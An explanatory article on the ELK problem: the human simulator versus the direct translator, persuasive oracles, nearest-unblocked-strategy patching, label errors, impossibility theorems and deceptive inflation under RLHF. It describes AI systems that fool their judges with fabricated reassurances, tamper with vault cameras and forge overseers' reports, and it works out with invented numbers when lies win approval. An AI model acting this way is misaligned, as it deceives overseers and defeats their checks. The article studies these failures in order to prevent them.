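# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge and its relation to persuasive AI answers

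## Question-answering AIs and the two worries about their answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. A model that predicts the world well has to learn a great deal about it, and most of this never appears in the model's output. Researchers call this hidden part the model's latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. They also described one way such training can fail, which is by producing what they called a human simulator, a model that answers each question with whatever a person looking at the evidence would believe. An older worry is that AIs learn to give convincing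 answers because those are the answers their trainers reward. In both cases, the person asking can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

### The vault and the diamond

ARC's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

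The core of this AI is the *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge how good the outcome looks in some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores highest. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, but this also causes the trouble, since the score depends only on how the video looks.

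Some complicated sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the simplest case: a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the stone. The person rating the video sees a diamond and approves. Alexander stresses that the AI may be quite capable of stopping the thief. But the ratings favour any outcome in which the camera shows a diamond, and the AI's own search could find the same trick without a thief.

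The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because it may stop working once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough. They also dislike the prospect of owners having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

They would rather ask the AI. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that limited sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is also simple, because it concerns an object in a room rather than what the AI is trying to do. If the AI honestly answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without learning how the tampering works.

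ARC adds a second output to the model, the *reporter*, which answers questions in words and shares all the internal computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening. Training the reporter requires examples with known answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a weak AI running the vault, whose attempts at tampering would be obvious to anyone watching. People see the video and the actions and write down their answers, which serve as the *labels*. The person who supplies the labels is the *judge*, a term that covers any person, or model standing in for a person, whose verdict on an answer becomes the training signal. The hope is that a reporter trained on the easy cases will still answer truthfully in the hard ones.

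Two very different reporters would fit these labels. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the judge both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks that one variable depends on another. Given the first part of a video and the actions, the predictor computes probabilities for all the other nodes in its net, including the rest of the video. The judge's net has its own nodes, one of which might stand for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such node. It might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

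The *direct translator*, the reporter ARC wants, computes the judge's nodes from the predictor's. In this example, it searches the points in space for the diamond, checks which of the judge's categories covers its coordinates, and answers accordingly. If the predictor's net places the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator answers that it is there, whatever the camera shows.

The *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part from the predictor. It uses the judge's way of reasoning to compute what a person would conclude from them. If the video shows a diamond on its pedestal, a person would conclude that the diamond is there, so the reporter answers "yes". It doesn't use anything the predictor had worked out about a photograph over the lens. In ARC's wording, the direct translator fills in what the human should believe,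 while the human simulator fills in what the human would believe after seeing that video and those actions. The two agree wherever the judge understands the situation, so correct labels on easy cases cannot distinguish them. They give different answers when the vault AI finds a plan that would deceive the judge, and the human simulator's "yes" then lets the plan through.

For Christiano and colleagues, a false answer counts as a failure of this kind only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model knows better. For example, the predictor might correctly forecast how a replica diamond will look on camera while the reporter affirms that the real one is in place. A mistake about something the predictor never worked out is a lack of ability and falls outside the problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the short announcement of the work, describes the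 core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The oracle and its critics

ARC's reporter is one part of a system that also acts. Much earlier, people had proposed building an AI designed only to answer questions, called an *oracle*. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes the design as one regularly proposed for making a superintelligent system safe. It is appealing because an AI that acts can do damage directly, whereas an oracle leaves every action to people, who can read the answer, think it over and decline to follow it.

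Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined question-answering AIs at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They did so because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved harder than expected, and they concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One danger they discuss is social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past a safeguard.

Yudkowsky (2008) had already made this criticism in *Dreams of Friendliness*, which describes the oracle as something that "every now and then, someone proposes". Its supporters tended to say that an oracle would need no goals, since it would just answer questions. Yudkowsky replies that answering questions itself requires demanding optimisation. The system has to decide what information to gather and how to think, then pick one response from all the possible ones, and whatever guides that choice acts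 as a goal. People overlook this because answering feels effortless to them. Somebody who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice the brain, the watch and the years of learning behind the reply.

Supporters also suggested sealing the AI in a box, so that it could affect the world only by talking to its operators. Yudkowsky answered that "human beings are not secure systems". Other people already get past their defenses often enough, and nobody patches the brain's vulnerabilities. A reader commented that an oracle does have an actuator, namely its advice.

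The essay begins with an AI that people reinforce by smiling at it. The designer reasons that happy people smile, so the AI will learn to make people happy. Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence will look for other ways to get the reward, and at the extreme might wire people's faces into smiles. The essay does not connect the smiles with the oracle, but the same argument applies if a judge's approval of an answer replaces the smile. The designer expects the oracle to earn approval by giving true answers that the judge recognises as true. Flattery can also earn approval, and so can a confident, detailed answer about something the judge cannot check. If training selects hard for approval, and such answers sometimes win more of it than true ones do, then training selects for them. The result is a *persuasive oracle*, an oracle whose training has favoured answers that convince the judge,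 whether or not they are true.

A persuasive oracle optimises for the judge's approval and needs no further aim. This makes it a different danger from social engineering as people usually imagine it, where the oracle uses conversation to pursue some aim beyond answering. Putting the oracle in a box does not help much, because it persuades through its answers, which the box lets out on purpose.

The harm depends on how often the convincing answer differs from the true one. If the judge can check an answer, a false one is unlikely to stay convincing for long. The argument is strongest for questions the judge cannot check, which are largely the ones people would want a superhuman oracle to answer.

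Yudkowsky claimed that getting an oracle to do what its designers had pictured was a large technical problem, not that nobody could build one. In the comments he added that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide, because Bostrom thought the idea might be important. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, is pursuing a later version of the proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a model that estimates how probable statements are, and whose training process avoids learning from the effects of the model's own answers once it is in use.

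### Forbidding the bad answers

Yudkowsky has a general argument against fixing an AI by penalising each bad behaviour once somebody spots it, which is a natural response to the persuasive oracle's manipulation. The argument appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, an online reference site that carried much of his writing on alignment. It uses a story about an AI with the goal of producing human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. When it grows capable enough to give people heroin, the programmers attach a penalty of 100 units of utility to doing so. The AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a drug that is not on the list. Once they have ruled out forcible drugging by the AI or by any machine, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to run an advertising campaign to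 persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers then penalise persuasion, and for a while the AI goes back to helping with the garbage.

In symbols, let Uᵢ be the AI's utility function in round i and Xᵢ the best option it can reach, which the programmers dislike. They devise a penalty Pᵢ that is meant to cover Xᵢ and everything bad about it, and the new utility function is

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

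where Pᵢ is negative for the options it covers. The AI's best option is now something harmless. Then its range of options widens, and the new optimum Xᵢ₊₁ turns out to be very like Xᵢ, altered just enough to fall outside Pᵢ. Whatever made Xᵢ score well is still in the utility function, and the near neighbours of Xᵢ share it.

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for this problem. First, the AI must be searching for options that satisfy some criterion, so that it can find another if one is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the options close to a bad one. The problem does not arise in tic-tac-toe, where one can list every square. Third, the AI must lack an exact specification of what its designers value. A chess program has one because the rules define a win, so nobody has to patch its definition of winning.

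Arbital's page is about actions, but its argument also applies to answers, since the possible replies to a question form a very rich domain. If the judge begins to penalise outright falsehoods, the nearest answer still permitted may be a misleading selection of true statements. If the judge then penalises omissions, the AI may bury the awkward fact deep in an appendix that nobody reads. A judge who could recognise every misleading answer would not need these patches.

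Whether this happens in practice depends on how hard the system searches, and Paul Christiano, the ELK report's first author, doubted that it would. In the comments on the page, he agreed that adding penalties to an explicit goal looked doomed, so he did not expect sensible people to build AI that way. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a rich space of options. He guessed that Christiano would say no and had in mind "approval agents", systems that choose the actions an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that even these would turn out to maximise something over such a space once somebody spelled out the design. This matters for an oracle because a careful judge might correct a mild lean towards pleasing answers, but a system searching for the most approved answer would search for ways around each correction.

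### Labels and verdicts

The two worries arose from different kinds of training. ARC's reporter learns by *imitation training*, which rewards the AI for matching a label that was fixed before the judge saw its answer. The persuasive oracle comes from *approval training*, which rewards the AI according to the verdict the judge gives after reading its answer.

Christiano (2021) considered both worries in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a few months before the ELK report. He imagines an AI that does a job, such as making money, and also answers questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into an account. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, its answers should mention the merger. Its training data come from questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano hopes that the AI will learn to answer as honestly as it can, but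 fears that it will learn to predict how a human would answer, as what was later named the human simulator does. He warns that under any loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, an AI can learn to give whatever answers minimize the loss, and that it will then answer badly wherever people cannot tell a good answerer from a bad one. He calls this general failure the "instrumental policy". Such an AI predicts the label if the loss measures distance from a label, and tries to win over the judge if the loss measures disapproval.

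Seen this way, the two failures look like one failure under two scoring rules, and informal accounts often treat them as the same. Astral Codex Ten describes the bad reporter as telling people what they expect to hear in one place and what they want to hear in another. In one of Alexander's invented exchanges, a questioner asks such an AI for a superintelligent insight and is delighted to be told that all problems are the fault of the people he already dislikes. ARC's definition doesn't require that the answer please anyone. Its human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing a video and a list of actions, so if the video showed an empty pedestal, it would report that the diamond was gone, even if that was unwelcome news. This leaves open whether the human simulator is the same thing as the persuasive oracle.

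## How training on human labels can produce a human simulator

To show how training can produce a human simulator, Christiano and colleagues imagine a test case in which the predictor and the judge each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net consists of nodes joined by arrows, and it gives the probability of each value of a node given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together these probabilities determine a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. Drawing an example from the net is easy, because one can start at the top and pick a value for each node in turn. Inference, which here means working backwards from footage to its hidden causes, is much harder, because it requires finding the explanations that fit the footage and weighing them against each other.

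### Two nets and two reporters

The predictor makes its inferences from the actions and the first part of the video. The judge also sees the later footage, but has to interpret it with a different net, which may lack things the predictor has learned. The judge uses the footage and the actions to infer a distribution over the nodes of this net, then answers each question from the relevant nodes.

Christiano had written the judge's half of this as a formula in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Let s stand for a possible history of the world, O(s) for what the cameras would record in that history, ω for what they did record, and q for the question. An ideal judge's answer is then

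HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The judge keeps only the histories that would have produced this footage, works out how probable each one is, and uses those probabilities to answer. The human simulator computes this whole function, with the predictor's forecast in place of ω. The direct translator uses only the last step, Answer, and applies it to the predictor's own distribution, translated into the judge's nodes.

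Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the two answers can differ widely. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping it and a 1% chance of tampering with its own sensors so that all looks well. The plan may also include a step that looks innocuous, such as reading one memory location over and over, but can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% whenever the step occurs. The judge notices the step but sees no significance in it, and so keeps the estimate at 1%.

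The video then shows a diamond. The judge thought tampering and a successful defence equally likely beforehand, so the judge now gives each a probability of about 50%. The predictor's odds are 49 to 1 in favour of tampering, so its probability that the diamond is really there is about 2%. The direct translator reports 2% and the human simulator reports 50%, although both have access to the same predictor.

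To show that the argument doesn't depend on vague words like "diamond", Christiano and colleagues also wrote it out for Conway's Game of Life, a toy universe in which the cells of a grid live or die by three fixed rules. The people in this universe see only counts of live cells in large blocks. They explain changes in the counts by positing objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor tracks the cells themselves. There are two ways to answer whether such an object is at some location, and each fits into a few lines of pseudocode. The direct translator adds up the probability of every cell history with the right pattern of cells at that location. The human simulator converts the cells into counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them.

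A more serious objection is that real networks don't do all their inference in a single Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, and expect real models to mix heuristics, deduction and much else. But they would find it odd if a training method worked on such models and failed on a simple Bayes net, and they think this mixture would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train. They want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if it has one plausible way to fail. The test case therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

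### Why correct labels leave a tie

If a robber takes the diamond in full view of the camera, the judge's label is "no, it is gone", and both reporters give that answer. Neither reporter has any loss on this example or on any other that the judge labels correctly, so collecting more such examples does not help. Examples on which the reporters differ would not help either, because the judge would label them incorrectly, with the same answer the human simulator gives.

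The choice then depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Christiano and colleagues do not find it obvious which reporter gradient descent would reach. Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome to a coin flip. Many researchers are more hopeful. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano draws on seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers and reports that a large fraction of the optimists seemed to expect that some strategy would get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly.

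*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that training on human labels produces honest answers. Suppose a model is given several days of video and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. If it predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice, its answers should reveal this. But a model that predicts the world well already represents the people in it, including those who write the labels. It can therefore predict their answers just by looking up what will go into the training set. Answering honestly requires rules that connect the model's own concepts to natural language, and those rules take a lot of information to specify.

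In Christiano's illustrative example, suppose the model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify, the part that answers honestly takes 10,000, and the part that predicts human answers takes 1,000. If training favours short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a solution's initial probability, the model that predicts human answers is 9,000 bits shorter and so starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the honest one.

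The post also proposes a way to cancel the advantage, which is to make the honest part pay for itself. Training would build both answering parts and half of the world model first, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half, which contains the facts about how people talk, on the condition that the two parts agree on the training questions. Very few ways of filling it in would have people using language correctly, perhaps one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the condition itself supplies about 10,000 bits of the description. The total comes to

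(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which equals the cost of predicting human answers alone. That levels the two without favouring honesty. For a positive preference, Christiano adds a second, more careful labelling process that catches some of the first one's mistakes. A model that predicts the simple process then no longer fits the data. A model could still learn to predict the careful process, but if that takes 2,000 bits rather than 1,000, the honest combination is the cheapest one left. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic" and expected few of the details to survive. A researcher who worked on the proposal with Christiano went on to list numerous faults in it, and patches for some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

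By the time of the ELK report, Christiano had come to think that the problem had a harder version than the one in which the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. Even if training prevents that reuse, the reporter can build its own model of people, which may still be simpler than translating from an unfamiliar ontology. ARC's penalties on the reporter are attempts to make training favor translation over human simulation in this harder version.

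### Twenty wrong labels

Human judges make mistakes, and some of these mistakes make training favor the human simulator over the direct translator instead of leaving the two tied. Suppose 20 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, all because people mistook a reflection for the diamond, and the predictor correctly represents the pedestal as empty each time. The direct translator contradicts those 20 labels, so it matches 99.8% of the set. The human simulator predicts that people will mistake the reflection for the diamond, so it repeats their errors and matches all 10,000 labels, which gives it a lower loss.

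To outweigh this, a built-in preference for honesty would have to be worth more than 208 bits, measured as before. Under a common loss function, a reporter that gives probability p to the label has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. The direct translator minimises its loss by giving its own answer a probability of 99.8% each time. It then loses about 9 bits on each of the 20 wrong labels and a tiny amount on each of the others, 208 bits in all. The human simulator can be certain every time and loses almost nothing. A preference strong enough to make up the difference means that, before the labels are taken into account, training must favour the direct translator by more than 2²⁰⁸ to 1. In Christiano's illustration, the built-in preference favoured the human simulator by 9,000 bits.

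A single wrong label among the 10,000 would give the direct translator a penalty of about 15 bits. The penalty also grows with the dataset. At the same error rate, it is about 2,080 bits for 100,000 labels and 20,800 for a million, while the preference stays the same. This is why Christiano warns in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that even a small advantage for predicting human answers will dominate in a large enough dataset.

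In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues say that honesty in some sense requires "zero systematic error", but they allow for a margin of error. If a training method favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it will also do so when they are slightly imperfect, and a stronger preference tolerates more imperfection. A method that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because its training set will then probably contain no errors. The example above has 20 times that rate. A method that needs a billion examples would need an error rate of around one in a billion. They think people could achieve that rate with realistic levels of care and paranoia, although taking such care over every label might cost too much.

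Some labeling mistakes do no harm. In Christiano's example, a person counting the chairs in a room misses one hidden behind something else. If the model has not detected the chair either, its honest answer still agrees with the label. Unpredictable mistakes also matter less. Suppose that only 8 of the 20 wrong labels come from the reflection and the other 12 are slips of the finger. Both reporters get the slips wrong, so the slips add about 134 bits to the human simulator's total, and its advantage shrinks from 208 bits to about 74.

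However, a capable enough model may be able to predict the slips as well. Yudkowsky made this point earlier with a story about strawberries. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The designers want the AI to learn about strawberries, but the button press also depends on the second person's eyes, beliefs and hand. If that person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the object is a scarf, an AI that took account of the peel would predict the label better than one that considered only whether the object was a strawberry. Anything that influences the label helps to predict it, so the most accurate model of the labels has to include the person who produces them. As models improve, a simulator can match the labels more closely by predicting more of the judge's errors that had seemed random.

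Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially their own counterexample, but differ from Yudkowsky over which part to work on first. Yudkowsky stressed the mistakes in the labels. They put those second, partly because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels, and partly because nobody can say how much error is tolerable until there is a method that favours honesty. The two positions are compatible, since training needs both a method that favours honesty and labels accurate enough that errors don't overwhelm that preference.

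In their appendix, Christiano and colleagues list several ways to reduce the damage. The most important is to change what training rewards. If the reporter has to reproduce the judge's exact answer, a human simulator has an advantage even on correct labels, because it can predict the judge's arbitrary choices of wording. They would instead have the reporter produce two answers, and penalise one only when the judge finds it unambiguously worse. An honest answer is then penalised only if the judge confidently prefers a false one. In effect, this replaces imitation training with approval training, because the judge now has to read the AI's answers before giving a verdict.

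They would also train an AI critic to point out how the judge might be mistaken, so that the judge abstains in doubtful cases. They concede in a footnote that a sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, but hope that methods such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge, would protect against this. Finally, if a handful of bad labels determines which reporter training produces, those labels should have an unusually large influence on its answers in confusing situations. Software could look for them, and people could then recheck or discard them.

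### The impossibility theorems

A reader of Christiano's post objected that questions have no "real" answer, only answers that humans find useful. Christiano replied that nobody had a precise general definition of answering honestly, but that some cases were clear. If a model has worked out that someone entered a datacentre and then altered the surveillance logs, but it reports that no one entered, its answer is wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition and use it to prove how training on a judge's feedback can fail.

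Causal influence diagrams are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score that training rewards. In one example that uses them, the agent reads a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and somebody asks it whether the sun was shining. The sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody recorded it, so the developers cannot make the score depend on it directly.

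Let Y be the variable in question, D the agent's answer and paᴰ the information the agent has when it answers. M\* is the true model of the environment, and Mᴬ is the model that represents the agent's beliefs. The answer D = y is *truthful* if and only if Y = y in the real environment. It is *honest* if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | paᴰ) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | paᴰ)

with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess. If an agent gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, it answers honestly by saying that the sun is shining. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time and passes on one of the rare bad calls. The definition applies to whole agents too, and an agent counts as honest only if all its answers are.

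Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to settle the question, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. But training can reward only what the judge believes is true. In their model, the judge forms a best guess E, and the agent scores 1 if its answer D equals E and 0 otherwise. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if its way of answering earns the highest expected score under each of them.

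By Theorem 5.1, if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the judge's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. The agent is scored on matching the judge's answer, so its best policy is to give the answer it expects from the judge, even when it believes a different answer is true. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general term for the human simulator.

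In the example with 20 wrong labels, the eight reflections would be learnable mistakes if they usually fool people. A random slip of the finger would not be, since the judge's most likely answer is still the right one. The theorem covers only agents with the highest possible score, so a direct translator that matches 99.8% of the labels isn't robustly capable in this sense, though it might still be useful. Training that accepts a slightly lower score to gain some other property could still produce such a translator.

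Theorem 5.2 covers the case in which the judge makes no mistakes during training. If the judge would be wrong under some condition that training does not include, and the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, then training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns from an engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned either to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference becomes visible only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

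The proof compares two scores, one that rewards the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards agreement with the judge. As long as the judge makes no mistakes, the same policies are best under both, so an agent that pursues the second does perfectly in training. It fails only later, when the judge's answer differs from the truth. This is a more general form of ARC's tie, which remains even though the two models here share the same variables and an honest agent has nothing to translate.

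The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent. If the simulator also performs perfectly in training, it follows almost immediately that training may produce the simulator. The proof does not give the probability of that outcome. The theorem would still apply to a method that produced honest agents nearly every time, as long as nobody could rule out its producing a simulator.

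The clearest solution is therefore a training method known to favour honest answers over simulating the human. A regulariser that reliably penalised simulators would do this, and some researchers argue that pretrained models already lean towards honesty. Developers could also use feedback that depends on the model's internal workings as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues recommend as future work. A judge who never erred would also remove the problem, but would have little need for the model's answers.

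Relaxing other assumptions is less likely to help. In the proofs, the agent and the developers agree on the variables and on what each question refers to, which leaves out ontology mismatch. Allowing for mismatch would probably make the problem worse, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. The judge also guesses from a correct model of the world, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

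The theorems of Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent cannot raise its score by changing the judge's mind, and this is the assumption that matters most for persuasion. Theorem 5.1 requires what they call an unmediated task, in which the agent's answer affects its score directly and through nothing else in the environment. The proof of Theorem 5.2 likewise compares the answer with a guess that the judge forms independently of it. Although Friedl and colleagues write about feedback and evaluation, their judge behaves like the judge in imitation training, whose label is fixed before the AI answers.

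## Predicting a belief and producing one

In approval training, the AI's answer can change the opinion the judge uses to score it, whereas the answer cannot affect the judge's label in imitation training.

Let q be the question and ω the evidence the judge sees, which in the vault is the video and the list of actions. Under imitation training the judge writes a label L, and the AI scores 1 if its answer a matches L and 0 otherwise. Its best answer is

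a(imitation) = argmaxₐ Pr(L = a | q, ω)

where "argmax" means the answer that makes the probability as large as possible. Under approval training the judge reads a and gives a verdict V, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The best answer is then

a(approval) = argmaxₐ Pr(V = 1 | q, ω, a)

In the second formula, the answer is to the right of the bar, among the things that influence the judge. An AI that maximises the first probability has to predict a belief that the question and the evidence have already determined, while an AI that maximises the second can also change that belief with its answer.

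The two formulas select the same answer whenever reading an answer doesn't change the judge's mind, because the verdict then depends only on whether the answer agrees with what the judge already thought. This is roughly true of a judge who reads a one-word answer and doesn't treat the AI as an authority. The ideal judge in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* updates only on the footage. In approval training, the judge updates on both the footage and what the AI has written, so the formulas can differ more when answers are longer. A judge who believes everything the AI writes will approve any answer, so the AI learns nothing from the verdicts.

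### Four answers about one diamond

Suppose a thief has taped a photograph over the camera lens and left with the diamond, and the predictor has worked this out. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal with a clock on the wall behind it. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Before reading any answer, the judge is 90% sure that the diamond is there, which is odds of 9 to 1. The AI can give one of four answers:

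- "Yes."
- "No."
- "Yes, and the scale under the pedestal has shown the same weight all night." (The scale shows nothing of the kind.)
- "No. The clock on the wall has not moved for an hour, so the camera is looking at a photograph." (This is true, and the judge can replay the video to check the clock.)

For simplicity, suppose the judge's chance of writing or approving an answer equals their confidence that it is right. Under imitation training, a score based only on the "yes" or "no" is 90% for either "yes" and 10% for either "no". Neither the story about the scale nor the observation about the clock raises the AI's score, because the judge has written the label before reading them.

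Under approval training, the explanations matter because the bare answers don't change the judge's odds. Suppose the false reassurance doubles the odds that the diamond is there, to 18 to 1, so that the judge approves it 95% of the time. The effect of pointing out the frozen clock depends on k, the number of times more likely the judge thinks a frozen clock would be if the diamond were gone than if it were safe. If k is 300, the odds become 300 to 9 that the diamond is gone, the judge approves the honest answer 97% of the time, and approval training favours the truth. If the judge finds the point about the clock hard to follow and k is only 30, approval of the honest answer falls to 77%, and training strongly favours the false reassurance.

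| Invented case | Bare yes | Bare no | Yes with false reassurance | No with evidence | Best under approval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 90% sure, evidence hard to follow (k = 30) | 90% | 10% | 95% | 77% | The lie |
| Judge 90% sure, evidence clear (k = 300) | 90% | 10% | 95% | 97% | The truth |
| Judge undecided, evidence hard to follow (k = 30) | 50% | 50% | 67% | 97% | The truth |
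| Judge 90% sure, evidence clear (k = 300), reassurance multiplies the odds by 50 | 90% | 10% | 99.8% | 97% | The lie |

There is a general rule behind the table. Let o be the judge's initial odds in favour of the false answer, and let r be the factor by which the reassurance raises them. The honest answer ends with odds of k/o in its favour and the lie with odds of r × o, so honesty wins when

k > r × o²

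With o = 9 and r = 2, k has to exceed 162. The odds are squared because the honest answer has to undo the judge's false belief and then make the judge as sure of the truth as the judge was of the falsehood. The threshold is only 2 for an undecided judge and 18 for one who starts out 75% sure of the falsehood, but nearly 20,000 for one who starts out 99% sure. A lie can therefore win approval without being eloquent if the evidence already favors the false answer.

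Checking the AI's claims can discourage false reassurance without making the AI answer honestly. Suppose the judge might ask for the scale's records, find that they don't exist, and reject the answer. If the chance of this is above 5%, the false reassurance scores below the bare "yes". The AI then does best to leave out the scale and just answer "yes", as a human simulator would. The honest answer still needs a k above 81 to beat the bare "yes".

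The AI has an incentive to mislead even when the diamond is safe and "yes" is the true answer. "Yes" with an invented scale reading gets 95% approval, compared with 90% for "yes" alone. Unless the AI has a true reason that convinces the judge equally well, approval training favours a true answer with false support.

A capable AI would also have far more than four answers to choose from, so the relevant comparison is between the most convincing honest answer and the most convincing answer of any kind. The honest answer has an advantage because real evidence often survives checking, but it can draw only on what happened.

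### Changing what the judge sees

An AI that runs the vault can change the judge's beliefs without writing anything persuasive. Suppose the reporter is a pure human simulator, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions x to which the reporter will answer "yes". The footage depends on the actions, so write it as ω(x). The planner chooses

x\* = argmaxₓ Pr(L = yes | q, ω(x))

The reporter still only predicts a belief, but the planner controls the evidence that belief depends on, so the system as a whole produces the belief it predicts. Christiano and colleagues write that if training finds the human simulator, the vault AI again has an incentive to tamper with its sensors whenever that would fool the person watching, which is the problem the reporter was meant to solve.

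In an example with invented numbers, one plan locks the doors, which keeps the diamond safe 80% of the time and leaves the camera alone. Another lets the thief take the diamond and covers the lens with a photograph of it, which looks convincing 99% of the time. Asked whether the diamond is safe, a person who sees it on the video says "yes" 90% of the time, and a person who sees an empty pedestal says "yes" 2% of the time. A planner using the human simulator scores the first plan at 72% and the second at 89%, so it chooses the photograph. With a direct translator, the scores would be 80% and 0%.

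A planner can alter other evidence besides camera footage. The owner might send somebody to visit the vault and write a report. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. The judge would then read a reassuring message that appears to come from a trusted colleague, and a reporter that only predicts the judge's belief would answer "yes".

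The search can be part of training. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a forum discussion, describes ARC's hope of training an AI directly on how much its overseers like the actions it proposes. If the overseers have all the information the model has, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. If the model has information they lack, they may like an action whose consequences they would hate. ELK is meant to give them that information before they decide.

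Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when the judge sees only part of the situation. Let s be everything that happens during a task and O(s) the part of it that the judge observes. The true value of s is its return, G(s), the total reward it contains. The judge doesn't see s, and so forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which sequences of events s′ could lie behind the observations. The value the judge assigns is the average return under that belief:

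G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

with the sum running over all the possible sequences s′. Lang and colleagues assume that the judge chooses noisily between two examples, and picks the better-looking one more often the larger the gap in G_obs. Given enough comparisons, standard RLHF then learns G_obs, up to a constant, in place of G. A policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, has a true average value J and an apparent average value J_obs, and training maximises J_obs.

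The gap between the two has two parts. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the return under a policy, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. From the definitions,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF chooses a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. Compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs, it looks better and is worse, so by this equation it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ *deceptive inflation*, because the judge overrates the policy more, and a lower E⁻ *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking bad. By their Theorem 4.5, at least one of the two must occur if the same events always produce the same observations.

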